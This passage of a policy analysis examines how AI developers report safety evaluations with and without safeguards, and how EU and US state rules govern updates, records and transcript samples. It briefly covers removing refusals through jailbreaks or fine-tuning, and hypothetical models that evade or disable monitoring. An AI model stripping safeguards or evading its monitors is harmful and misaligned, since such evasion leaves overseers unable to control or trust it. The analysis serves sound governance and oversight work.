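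If the developer published only the 7, readers would think the model was nearly harmless, when only its refusals keep the number low. If it published only the 70, readers would overestimate what an ordinary user could obtain and learn nothing about whether the safeguards work. The 38 is also inadequate alone, because it depends on the attacker's methods. A second method that got around half of the remaining refusals would raise it to about 54.

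### The case for reporting both results

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models with and without safeguards and report both sets of results. Attackers can bypass a model's safeguards by jailbreaking it (using prompts designed to get around its refusals), fine-tuning it through a service the developer sells, or stealing its weights. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm this could cause. Tests with safeguards help show whether ordinary access is safe, but they give only a lower bound on the harm because testers cannot find every jailbreak.

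The two results together support decisions that neither supports alone:

| | The released model reliably refuses | The released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe behind the developer's own interface, if the weights are secure | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

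Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry. Because they had no access to helpful-only versions, they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 percent on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. A reader who saw only the ability scores would have thought the two models equally risky. With only 39 requests, GPT-4o's compliance rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, which is smaller than the gap between the models.

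The main objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the helpful-only version cannot do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether the released version refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a weak model still show whether the safeguards will be ready for a stronger one. This is a good reason to run the tests but a weaker one for making them a condition of release. A better reply may be that either argument can be wrong. If testers have underestimated the model's ability, for example, the refusals matter.

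### What companies had reported by early 2025

Bowen and colleagues reviewed published reports and found that companies rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons in its report on o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on. It wrote that the model refused more often than earlier models, but gave no refusal rate. Google also let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove, so the results without safeguards, which Google didn't report, were the more important ones.

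Anthropic, by contrast, tested "low-refusal" versions of its models and reported whether they crossed its thresholds, but gave no results for the versions it released. Meta published one sentence on weapons risks from Llama 3.1 405B, and readers could not tell which version it described. Alibaba reported a brief test of how often its released model complied with harmful requests. DeepSeek's V3 report contained no safety evaluation.

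Meta described some models in its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. A developer that reports a helpful-only score should therefore also state how often that version refused.

Bowen and colleagues would require companies to give their full results to an approved government body, but would let them publish only whether each version crossed a danger threshold. In the 100-task example, a company with a threshold of 50 would publish "above the threshold without safeguards, below it with them". Readers could then see that the company's safety claim depends on its safeguards, but not how far each score is from the threshold.

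### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two scores for each of four tests of practical biology skills, a raw score and one that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the model's raw score was 63.33 percent, below OpenAI's danger threshold of 80 percent. Counting its 16 refusals as correct raised the score to 90 percent, above the threshold. On each of the other three tests, both scores fell on the same side of the threshold.

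Evaluators can adjust for refusals in more than one way, however. SecureBio, which tested the same model before release, left refused questions out of its calculation instead of counting them as correct. The choice of method can greatly change a score, as the invented virology company's test also shows.

| How refusals count | Virology company (200 questions) | GPT-6 Astra (60 questions) |
|---|---|---|
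| As wrong answers | 31% | 63% |
| Left out | 69% | 86% |
| As correct answers | 86% | 90% |

The 86 percent for Astra is derived from the other two figures and was not published. Counting refusals as correct is the most cautious method, because it assumes the model knew every answer it withheld. A reader who sees only "refusal-adjusted" cannot tell which method a company used.

For several tests of a more advanced level of danger, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on some tests. It did worse on one, which involved predicting how changes to a protein affect its function (0.35 against 0.40), so removing refusals does not always reveal a model's full ability. OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its results table, which is a sensible precaution.

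The results with safeguards on are harder to interpret. On OpenAI's own set of the most severe biological requests, the model responded safely 99.8 percent of the time. SecureBio found that a safeguarded version refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused. The two organisations used different requests and different definitions of success, so both figures could be right. OpenAI compared the 82.9 percent with 66.2 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the new result look like a clear improvement. But in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refused more than 90 percent.

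"As released" can also mean several things. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks on the model alone, without the separate filters that check conversations in its products, so those results understate the protection in the products. The company also gives vetted security professionals a less restricted service. The model completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw with standard access, and 92 percent with vetted access. A report that gave only the 2.4 percent figure would be accurate for most users but would greatly understate what the model could do for anyone who obtained a vetted account, including someone who stole one.

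OpenAI reported how well the model resisted attacks as the number of attempts increased, counting the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. This is more informative than an average because an attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI also had outside testers check whether a jailbreak made the model less capable, which the calculation of 38 tasks does not account for.

### What the EU Code requires

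*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required a Model Report to compare the assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations", and suggested a target of doing this for every identified risk. The final text by Samwald and colleagues is less direct. Measure 7.3(1)(d)(ii) requires comparing the risks with safeguards in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited".

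A company would have a weak case for claiming that it had fully elicited a model with the model's refusals still on. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work that allows accurate measurement of the full range of what a model can do, and a test in which the model refuses 90 of 100 tasks does not measure that range. The Code's definition of "model" also normally includes advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

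Measure 7.3(1)(d)(ii) does not by itself require the company to supply two sets of scores, because it compares risks, and the Code lets companies express a risk as a label. The developer in the 100-task example could write that the risk was "critical" when fully elicited and "moderate" with safeguards, without reporting the scores of 70 and 7.

The separate duty to report all relevant results fills much of this gap, because a developer that has results both with and without safeguards must give both to the AI Office.

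A developer's argument for safety determines whether it has to obtain both numbers. Appendix 3.2 requires full elicitation in every full risk assessment, so a developer should always have something close to the 70. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the safeguards, including under attack, but only to a "breadth and depth appropriate for" how far the developer relies on them. If the developer argues that its model is safe because it refuses harmful requests, it needs the 7 and something like the 38. If it argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous, it may need to test the safeguards very little. The Code therefore comes close to treating one good argument as enough, a view that Bowen and colleagues reject.

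The Code also does not require developers to use the same tasks for both versions. A developer could measure ability with a science benchmark and safeguards with an unrelated set of harmful requests. Each result might be sound, but an official could not subtract one from the other to see how much protection the safeguards gave. Requiring at least one shared set of tasks for each major risk would solve this.

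Outsiders may eventually be able to produce the missing scores. Under the Code, a company's own testers and its outside evaluators get access to the version with the fewest safeguards before release. After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to both the most capable released version and its least-safeguarded counterpart, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator could then publish both the 70 and the 7, even if the company's public summary contained neither.

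### What the state laws leave open

California, New York and Illinois require summaries of results but don't specify which version of the model the developer must test. The developer in the example could report the 7, the 70 or just the 90 refusals, depending on which test its framework included in the official assessment. It could also use the helpful-only version in tests where the model did badly and the safeguarded version in tests where it did well. The lists of required contents would not require it to mention the switch.

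If the report describes safeguards that the developer's framework reserves for dangerous models, a careful reader can still infer that the model probably crossed the threshold without them. But the reader can't tell how far above the threshold the model was or how well the safeguards resist attack.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer's filters run only on the developer's computers, so they do not protect copies running elsewhere, and users can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. When Bowen and colleagues did this to models from the Llama 3 family, the models refused far less and kept their scores on the multiple-choice chemistry questions. For an open-weight version of the example model, the 70 is therefore close to what a determined attacker would get, and the 7 applies only to people who leave the refusals in place. OpenAI's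 tests of gpt-oss showed the same pattern.

The Code indirectly addresses the removal of safeguards from open-weight models. It requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way a company distributes its model, and names fine-tuning as an attack they should withstand (Samwald et al.). A company that released weights and relied on trained refusals would struggle to meet that standard. The state laws require the same contents for open-weight models as for others, so a developer could report a low score with safeguards on, even though any downloader could remove them. A missing helpful-only result could do the most harm for these models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

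Open-weight releases can also make other companies' reports out of date. Bowen and colleagues note that attack methods developed on open models may work on closed ones, so a closed model's score of 7 may become less reliable as attackers practise on open models.

### Safeguards built into the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of its training data so that the model never learns it. No version "without safeguards" then exists to test, and creating one would mean training a second model on the unfiltered data, at enormous cost. The final wording of the Code handles this better than the second draft did, because it lets a developer fully elicit the filtered model without training an unfiltered one.

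When a developer has filtered a subject out of the training data, a low helpful-only score is good evidence only if testers have tried to put the missing knowledge back. They could give the model a search tool or relevant documents, or fine-tune it on the subject. If the score rises from 20 to 25 percent, the filtering has held up well, but if it rises to 65, an attacker with good reference material could undo most of it. A useful report would give the scores before and after this attempt.

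### Developers with no helpful-only version

Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so no helpful-only version exists unless they build one. The Code's provisions on access mention such a version only "if it exists", but a company that read this as permission not to make one would still have to elicit the model fully under Appendix 3.2. If the model refuses most of a test, the company could hardly do that without training the refusals away or finding another reliable way around them.

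The substitutes are less convincing. Mild questions like those Bowen and colleagues used avoid refusals, but they measure knowledge rather than the ability to complete a dangerous task. Counting refusals as correct works well if a model refuses a few questions, but not if it refuses most of them. In the 100-task example, it would give a score of 97, when the true score is 70.

Developers can fairly object that a helpful-only model is dangerous because someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues think that strong security and tight limits on access can manage this risk. A small company without such security could delete the modified model after testing or have a government institute run the tests. The objection is weak for an open-weight developer, since anyone who downloads the model can make the same modification.

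## Which releases and updates require a report

Developers often train their models further after release, connect them to new tools and let them work longer on each task. Any of these changes could make earlier test results misleading. The state laws and the EU Code both require a new report after some changes. Under the state laws, the duty depends on how much the model has changed, while under the Code it depends on whether the company's reasons for considering the model safe still hold.

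### What the states leave to the developer

All three states require a transparency report for a new frontier model or, in the California Legislature's words, "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". None of their laws defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in its safety framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report.

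A developer could set a numerical threshold for when an update requires a report, such as a rise of five percentage points on any dangerous capability test, or it could write that it will consider all relevant factors. As with promises about testing, outsiders could hold the company only to the specific commitment. Unclear frameworks also make breaches harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reports that when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, the company said the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous.

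It is uncertain whether a developer could rely on absurdly lenient criteria, such as a framework that counts only complete retraining as a substantial modification. The developer could argue that the legislature deliberately left the decision to each company. The state's attorney general could reply that the phrase has an ordinary meaning that a company's definition cannot override. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models but do not have to publish a framework. The phrase must therefore have a meaning even when no company has defined it.

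### Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's criteria

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a two-part test to later versions of a model. The new version must have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and Google must believe that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. Google checks for such increases after rounds of post-training (the training that follows the large initial run), using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of its dangerous capability tests.

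Because both parts have to apply, a large improvement may not be enough to require a report. Suppose an update raises a model's score on a hacking test from 30 to 45 percent, and the danger threshold is 80 percent. Google could accept that performance had materially increased but conclude that its justification still held, since the model remained far below the threshold. This would avoid a lot of unnecessary paperwork, but the public would still have only the score of 30 percent and would not know that the model had moved almost a third of the way from there to the threshold.

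Read literally, Google's test also covers only gains in ability. It would therefore miss an update that left a model's abilities unchanged but made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, even though ordinary users would then get much more help with dangerous tasks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) serves as the company's framework for California. In it, OpenAI promises to update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. The promise covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. The framework does not use the phrase "substantially modified", and it contains no explicit rule on updates for a model released only in the United States.

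OpenAI could point to another passage, where it says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. One purpose of these tests is to determine whether a report needs updating, and OpenAI treats the EU's Model Reports and California's transparency reports as the same document. This passage might satisfy the statute, but it covers only when OpenAI might test a model, not what result would lead to a new report.

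Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In a 2025 proposal for federal law, it suggested that developers update a system card when they substantially modify a model, the same trigger the states use. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed requiring a system card for each covered release or major new capability. The newer trigger would be easier to apply because testers can demonstrate a new capability, whereas people can keep disputing whether a modification is substantial.

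### What counts as deploying a model

Under the New York State Senate's definition, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. California's law works the same way. According to a summary on Mondaq, its trigger is making a model available to a third party.

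The exclusion is sensible because without it, a developer would have to publish its report before outside evaluators could begin the tests that the report is supposed to describe. It is harder to apply when the testers are also customers. Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to 50 software companies for three months. If the companies complete a set of tasks and report their findings, the main purpose is evaluation. If they pay for access and use the model to find flaws in their own products, it looks much more like ordinary use, even if the developer calls it a beta test and asks for feedback. The laws do not specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's matters.

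This could cause a problem for Google, whose framework allows it to skip a full dangerous capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as to "a small number of trusted testers". If those testers were really early customers, the states would require a transparency report from Google when it might have no full assessment to summarise.

### Confidential summaries of risks from internal use

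A developer can use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report, because its own employees are not third parties. The model may still be dangerous during that time. For example, it could evade the developer's monitoring while doing real work with access to internal systems. California and New York therefore require large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

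The default interval is three months in both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions only this interval, but both laws allow others. A California developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while a New York developer must get the state's new AI office to agree to a different schedule. If a California developer chose to report once a year, a model could go from first internal use to public release before the state received anything, unless officials successfully argued that the schedule was unreasonable.

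New York exempts the summaries from its public records law, although the office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Neither state specifies what a summary should contain. The duty covers only assessments a developer has made, so a developer that made none would have nothing to send. But it would have trouble defending its framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

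Companies' frameworks suggest that these summaries may be fairly narrow. OpenAI applies its assessment process to internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks from circumventing oversight. Google pays particular attention to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. State officials may therefore learn much more about whether a model could escape monitoring than about whether an employee could misuse it.

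### When the EU Code requires an update

Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions under which the company said its justification would fail has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference computing (the computing power a model uses while working on a task). Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do.
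- The way people use the model, or the products that contain it, have changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Several of these can happen without the developer changing the model. Suppose that a month after a release, researchers discover a prompting method that raises the model's score on a weapons test from 20 to 60 percent. A developer that signed the Code would have to update its Model Report within a "reasonable amount of time". The states would not require a new transparency report, because the developer has deployed nothing new. The developer could leave the 20 percent score on its website, although it might break the ban on misleading statements by continuing to cite that score as evidence of safety.

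If the company deliberately changes a model, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. It has five business days after its own final approval to deliver the updated report to the AI Office, so the Office may receive it after the change is on the market. The extension of up to 15 business days for a first report is also available for updates. The updated report must cover everything in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and include a log of what changed and why. The company may reuse any earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

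For its most capable models, a company must also provide an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined its justification. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every systemic risk the company has identified.

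OpenAI's account of this rule is more lenient than the rule itself. Its framework requires no update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception omits "materially" and also requires that the model's propensities and affordances have not changed. If OpenAI gave a model a new tool that made little difference to its abilities, it could skip the update under its own wording but not under the Code's.

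### Models that are similarly safe or safer

Companies often release models that are no more dangerous than existing ones, and a full assessment of each would take up testers' time for little benefit. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore lets a company rely partly on its work on an earlier model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, the new model has to meet these conditions:

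- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model's scores on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There is no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

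If the model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary. It must still justify its use of the exemption in a Model Report, so the AI Office can check the comparison.

A reference model must either have been through a full risk assessment, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The older models may never have had such an assessment, but this is becoming less important because few new frontier models will score as low as models from early 2025. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

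### When a changed model becomes a new one

State laws always require a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, but not always when it releases a modified one. A developer might therefore prefer to describe its latest release as a version of an old model. The laws do not explain how to distinguish a new model from a modified one. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so it could release several generations of products from one run and have to report only on substantial changes.

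The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, similarly place the start of a model's life "at the start of the large pre-training run". According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider's own later work on that model, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. Whether a model counts as new matters less here than it would in the states, because an updated Model Report must contain the same kinds of information as a first report.

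Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which the European Commission expects to happen only in exceptional circumstances. Its duties are then limited to the modification. If the original model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, the modifier would need to use more than

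2.4 × 10^26 / 3 = 8 × 10^25 operations.

Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so a customer could remove them and sell the modified model without having to submit a Model Report. The AI Office would then have to rely on the original provider's report, which is another reason for that report to include results from a helpful-only version.

### One model over a year

Suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the Code finishes training a model in January 2027, using 2.4 × 10^26 operations, and releases it in the United States and the EU in April.

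| 2027 | What the developer does | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Staff use the model internally | Confidential summaries of any internal-use risk assessments | Lighter tests, but no Model Report yet |
| April | Releases the model | Transparency report | Model Report |
| June | Adds reinforcement learning, which raises a hacking score from 40 to 52 percent | Depends on the developer's framework | Updated report if the justification is materially undermined |
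| August | Lets the model use ten times as many tokens per task | Probably nothing | As in June |
| September | Gives the model a web browser and a terminal | Probably nothing | As in June |
| November | Releases a small distilled version | Depends on how the developer made it | Model Report, possibly with reduced testing |
| December | Makes no further changes | Nothing | Six-month update, if the last report was in June |

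The AI Office should at least know about the model during the months of internal use, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching, or expecting to reach, the EU threshold for systemic risk. The notification includes an estimate of the training compute, according to PPC Land, but officials can learn little from that estimate about how dangerous the model is.

The August and September changes do not alter the model's weights, so the developer could argue that it has not released a modified version. The states' definition of a frontier model seems to support this argument, because it concerns how a developer trained the model. Google's checks compare versions after further training, so they would not normally detect these changes either. But either change can make a model far more capable, which is presumably why the Code names both.

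Whether the Code requires an update in those months depends on how well the company tested the model at launch. If those tests gave the model a browser, a terminal and the larger token budget, the results still apply and the justification probably holds. If the company tested the model as a chatbot with no tools, it may need to repeat much of its assessment.

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the small model's own training takes 2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer trains it from scratch on the larger model's answers, it is well below the states' threshold of 10^26 and probably needs no transparency report, even if it has learned a lot about hacking. If the developer instead cuts the large model down and retrains what remains, the operations used to train the large model count too. The result is a frontier model, and the developer has to decide whether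 it is substantially modified. Two products with nearly identical abilities could therefore have different reporting duties.

In the EU, the small model is above the 10^25 threshold either way. The company could use the large model as its safe reference model, provided the small one scores no higher and its safeguards are no weaker. Distillation can copy skills without copying every refusal, so the company would need to retest the refusals before relying on the exemption.

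The December deadline applies even if the company decided that neither the larger budget nor the new tools were material. Both changed the model's affordances after the June report, so the exception for unchanged models does not apply. The company could avoid the update only if it was about to release a more capable model or if the current model qualified as similarly safe.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

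The June update raised the hacking score by 12 points. The developer could instead have released three updates that raised it by 4 points each, from 40 to 44, 48 and 52 percent. Suppose its framework treats an increase as substantial only if it is larger than the margin of error, and the test has 400 questions. If testers treat the scores as independent, the 95 percent margin for the difference between 40 and 44 is

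1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 400 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 400) ≈ 0.068, or about 7 percentage points.

Each 4-point increase is within that margin. If the developer compares each update with the previous version, it never has to publish a new report, although the total increase of 12 points is well outside the margin. If it compares each update with the version in its last report, the second update is already 8 points higher and needs a report.

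The state laws do not specify which earlier version a new one should be compared with. An "existing frontier model" could be the one in the last transparency report or the one the developer released a week ago. Google's framework largely solves this problem by comparing new versions with the last one that had a full dangerous capability assessment, so lighter checks in between do not change the baseline. But if Google fully assesses an intermediate version without publishing a report on it, later versions would be compared with results the public has never seen.

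The Code makes splitting a large change into smaller ones much less useful. The test under Measure 7.6 is whether the company's justification still holds, and three small changes can undermine it as much as one large change. For the company's most capable models, the six-month rule also requires an update after any change in capabilities, so splitting would usually delay reporting by six months at most. A company also could not easily use Appendix 2 to build a chain in which each model is only slightly more capable than its reference model. A reference model must have completed a full assessment unless it was released before the Code, so a model that skipped parts of its own assessment would not seem to qualify.

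Developers usually make frequent small updates to fix faults and improve their products, and a full report on every change would overwhelm testers and readers. Exempting small changes is therefore reasonable, as long as the developer measures their combined effect. The developer could promise in its framework to compare each release with the version covered by its last published report, using the same tests. New York's office could also try to require that comparison through rulemaking.

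## Records, samples and redactions

A developer can compare a new version of a model with an old one only if it still has the old tests and results. Outsiders need the same material to check a published score, so an official who doubts the score two years later can't check it if the company kept nothing else. Similarly, the recitals of the European Commission's Code of Practice warn that information about the lead-up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company knows about it.

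An outsider can check a score by regrading the model's saved answers or by running the test again. Regrading is cheaper and does not require the model. If the answers to a safety test are saved, outsiders can correct grading errors, as the CORE-Bench team did for Claude Opus 4.5.

Rerunning a test can expose a fabricated or careless score, but it is less useful against selective disclosure. Anyone who read the hypothetical virology company's transcripts (the full records of what the model received and wrote) would soon notice the 110 refusals. But someone who reran the test with the same safeguards would get about 31 percent again and might conclude that the company had been honest. To find the undisclosed score of 71 percent, an outsider would also need a list of every test the company had run.

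### What replication needs

To repeat a test properly, another team needs most of the following.

| Material | Why it matters | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot (a saved copy of the exact version tested) | Later updates can change the score | The developer deletes the copy after retiring the model |
| Test items and answer key | Different questions make a different test | Hazardous content, or fear that publication will spoil the test |
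| Code and tools | A better scaffold can nearly double a score | Trade secrets, and websites that change |
| Prompts and settings | These include the token budget, the number of attempts and the active safeguards | Nobody wrote them down |
| Seeds (numbers that fix the software's random choices) | They make two runs more alike | Large models can answer differently even with the same seed |
| Transcripts | They show refusals and software faults | Hazardous answers |
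| Grading records | They show how each answer earned its mark | An automated grader may itself be a retired model |

The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent" results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. It does not require an exact match, which is rarely possible, so a second score of 33 percent would support a first score of 31 percent.

Retired models are the hardest obstacle to repeating a test, because documentation cannot replace the model itself. Storing the weights costs little compared with training them. But a signatory generally has to protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them, so keeping an old helpful-only version could mean protecting a dangerous model for years. Deleting it ends that duty but makes the test impossible to repeat. A developer could reasonably delete such a version if it kept the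 transcripts, which could still be regraded.

Hazardous test items are easier to deal with. They can't be published, but a government institute could hold the questions and rerun the test, much as STREAM lets an independent party vouch for details that a developer withholds.

### The replication duty in California and New York

Two bills would have made developers keep much of this material. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required a developer to assess before release whether its model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. The developer would also have had to record the tests and results it used, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep that record for as long as the model was available, plus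 five years. New York's first RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), repeated the phrase about replication and set an equivalent retention period.

New York's clause was broader than California's, which covered only the tests behind that one assessment. It applied to tests used in any assessment that the act or the developer's own safety protocol required. Under it, the virology company would have had to keep a replicable record of the 71 percent result if its protocol had promised a helpful-only test, but it could probably have avoided this by writing a vague protocol.

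Both clauses had other weaknesses. Developers had to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible", and they did not have to keep a copy of the model. Neither clause gave outsiders a right to see the record. The commentator thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, counted the chance to examine and replicate safety test results among the bill's benefits, but under the final text third parties could have repeated a test only if somebody showed them the details.

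Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, but New York's replication clause became law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the Assembly's version of the bill, including the clause, and dates its enactment to December 19, 2025. The act was to take effect 90 days later, on March 19, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed that text and replaced it with one that has no equivalent clause. Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York therefore appears to have had a replication duty in force for eight days, although developers had little reason to act on a law that was about to change.

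The main published objections to these bills concerned other provisions. An industry coalition that included the trade association CCIA (2024) requested a veto of SB 1047, objecting that developers would be liable for what other people did with modified models. Hedger (2025), writing for the trade association NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, objected to the bill's vague standards, its liability for misuse and its contribution to a patchwork of state laws, but did not mention test records. He also argued that the bill compelled speech, citing a 2024 federal appeals court decision about businesses having to give opinions on the harms of their own services. That argument is much weaker against a duty to keep private records.

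The closest thing to an objection is in R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter from technology groups about an earlier version of the bill. It warns against "fixed documentation criteria" that technological progress might make obsolete. This is a fair worry about rules that prescribe particular forms or tests, but it does not fit the replication clause well, because the clause would have let a developer run any tests it liked as long as it recorded how it ran them.

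The bill's supporters do not seem to have singled out the clause either. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, defended the act as a basic floor of safety and complained that companies had released models without public safety cards. The clause probably disappeared because the bill's whole text was replaced. Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that City & State New York (2025) described as a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, which has no replication clause.

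Without the record-keeping duty, the state laws are harder to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An attorney general who follows up a tip may find that the company no longer has the transcripts. New York's AI office could try to restore the duty by regulation, but the provision that lets it consider additional requirements mentions reporting and publication, not record-keeping. Developers would also point out that the legislature repealed the clause that imposed the duty.

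### What developers must still keep

| Rule | What the developer keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Test details sufficient for replication | While the model is available, plus five years |
| First RAISE Act (repealed) | Test details sufficient for replication | While the model is deployed, plus five years |
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Detailed description of evaluations, with results and strategies | Ten years from release |
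| California, New York and Illinois | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |

For most models, Measure 10.1 sets a longer period than the abandoned clauses did. The EU's ten years run from a model's release. For a model that stays on the market for two years, New York's first act would have required seven years in total. The New York period would have been longer than the EU's only for a model that stayed on the market for more than five years.

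Under Measure 10.1, a signatory has to keep only a description of its tests, which it gives to the AI Office on request. The measure does not mention transcripts, code or a copy of the model, so an official could be unable to regrade any answers even if the description included the prompts, the token limit and every score. It's also unclear whether the ten-year rule applies to the company's records of its key decisions, such as why it stopped testing, because the Code introduces those records after the rule and gives no period for them.

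The Code's definition of reproducibility may fill part of this gap, because reproducibility is one element of the scientific rigour that the Code calls for in a full risk assessment. A company can demonstrate it by having independent teams repeat its tests, or by securely giving the AI Office adequate amounts of its data, code, methods and elicitation techniques. The Code gives these only as examples, and it also lists the use of publicly available interfaces, standards and tools. A company that ran a published benchmark through its own public interface could therefore argue that anyone can repeat the test, although this would stop being true once the company retired the model.

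The states require much less. Under California's section 22757.12, a developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, and New York and Illinois have the same rule. None of the three requires a developer to keep the evidence behind the unredacted parts.

The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement to keep audit reports for as long as "a frontier model is deployed" plus five years. The act does not specify which model, so a company that always has one deployed might have to keep every report indefinitely. But the audit report covers whether the company complied with the act and need not contain any test data.

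### Five random samples per evaluation

A Model Report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The states have no such requirement.

Five samples will usually reveal a common fault but not a rare one. A fault might be a crashed tool or a refusal that the company marked as a wrong answer. If a share p of the transcripts contains a fault, the chance that n random samples include at least one is

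1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 98% | 4 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

The virology company is in the top row, since its model refused 110 of 200 questions. Five samples from that test would almost certainly include a refusal and would have an 87 percent chance of including two or more. An official would probably notice and ask how the company had scored the refusals. If a search tool had crashed in 5 percent of attempts, five samples would probably not show it.

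These figures assume that the sample is a small fraction of all the transcripts. If only two of the company's 200 transcripts were faulty, an official would have to read 155 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the faulty ones.

Rare events matter most in tests of a model's behaviour. A model that tries to disable its monitoring once in every 100 attempts is a serious problem, but five samples would miss this behaviour about 95 percent of the time. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to supply any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but a company must first find the transcript and recognise its importance.

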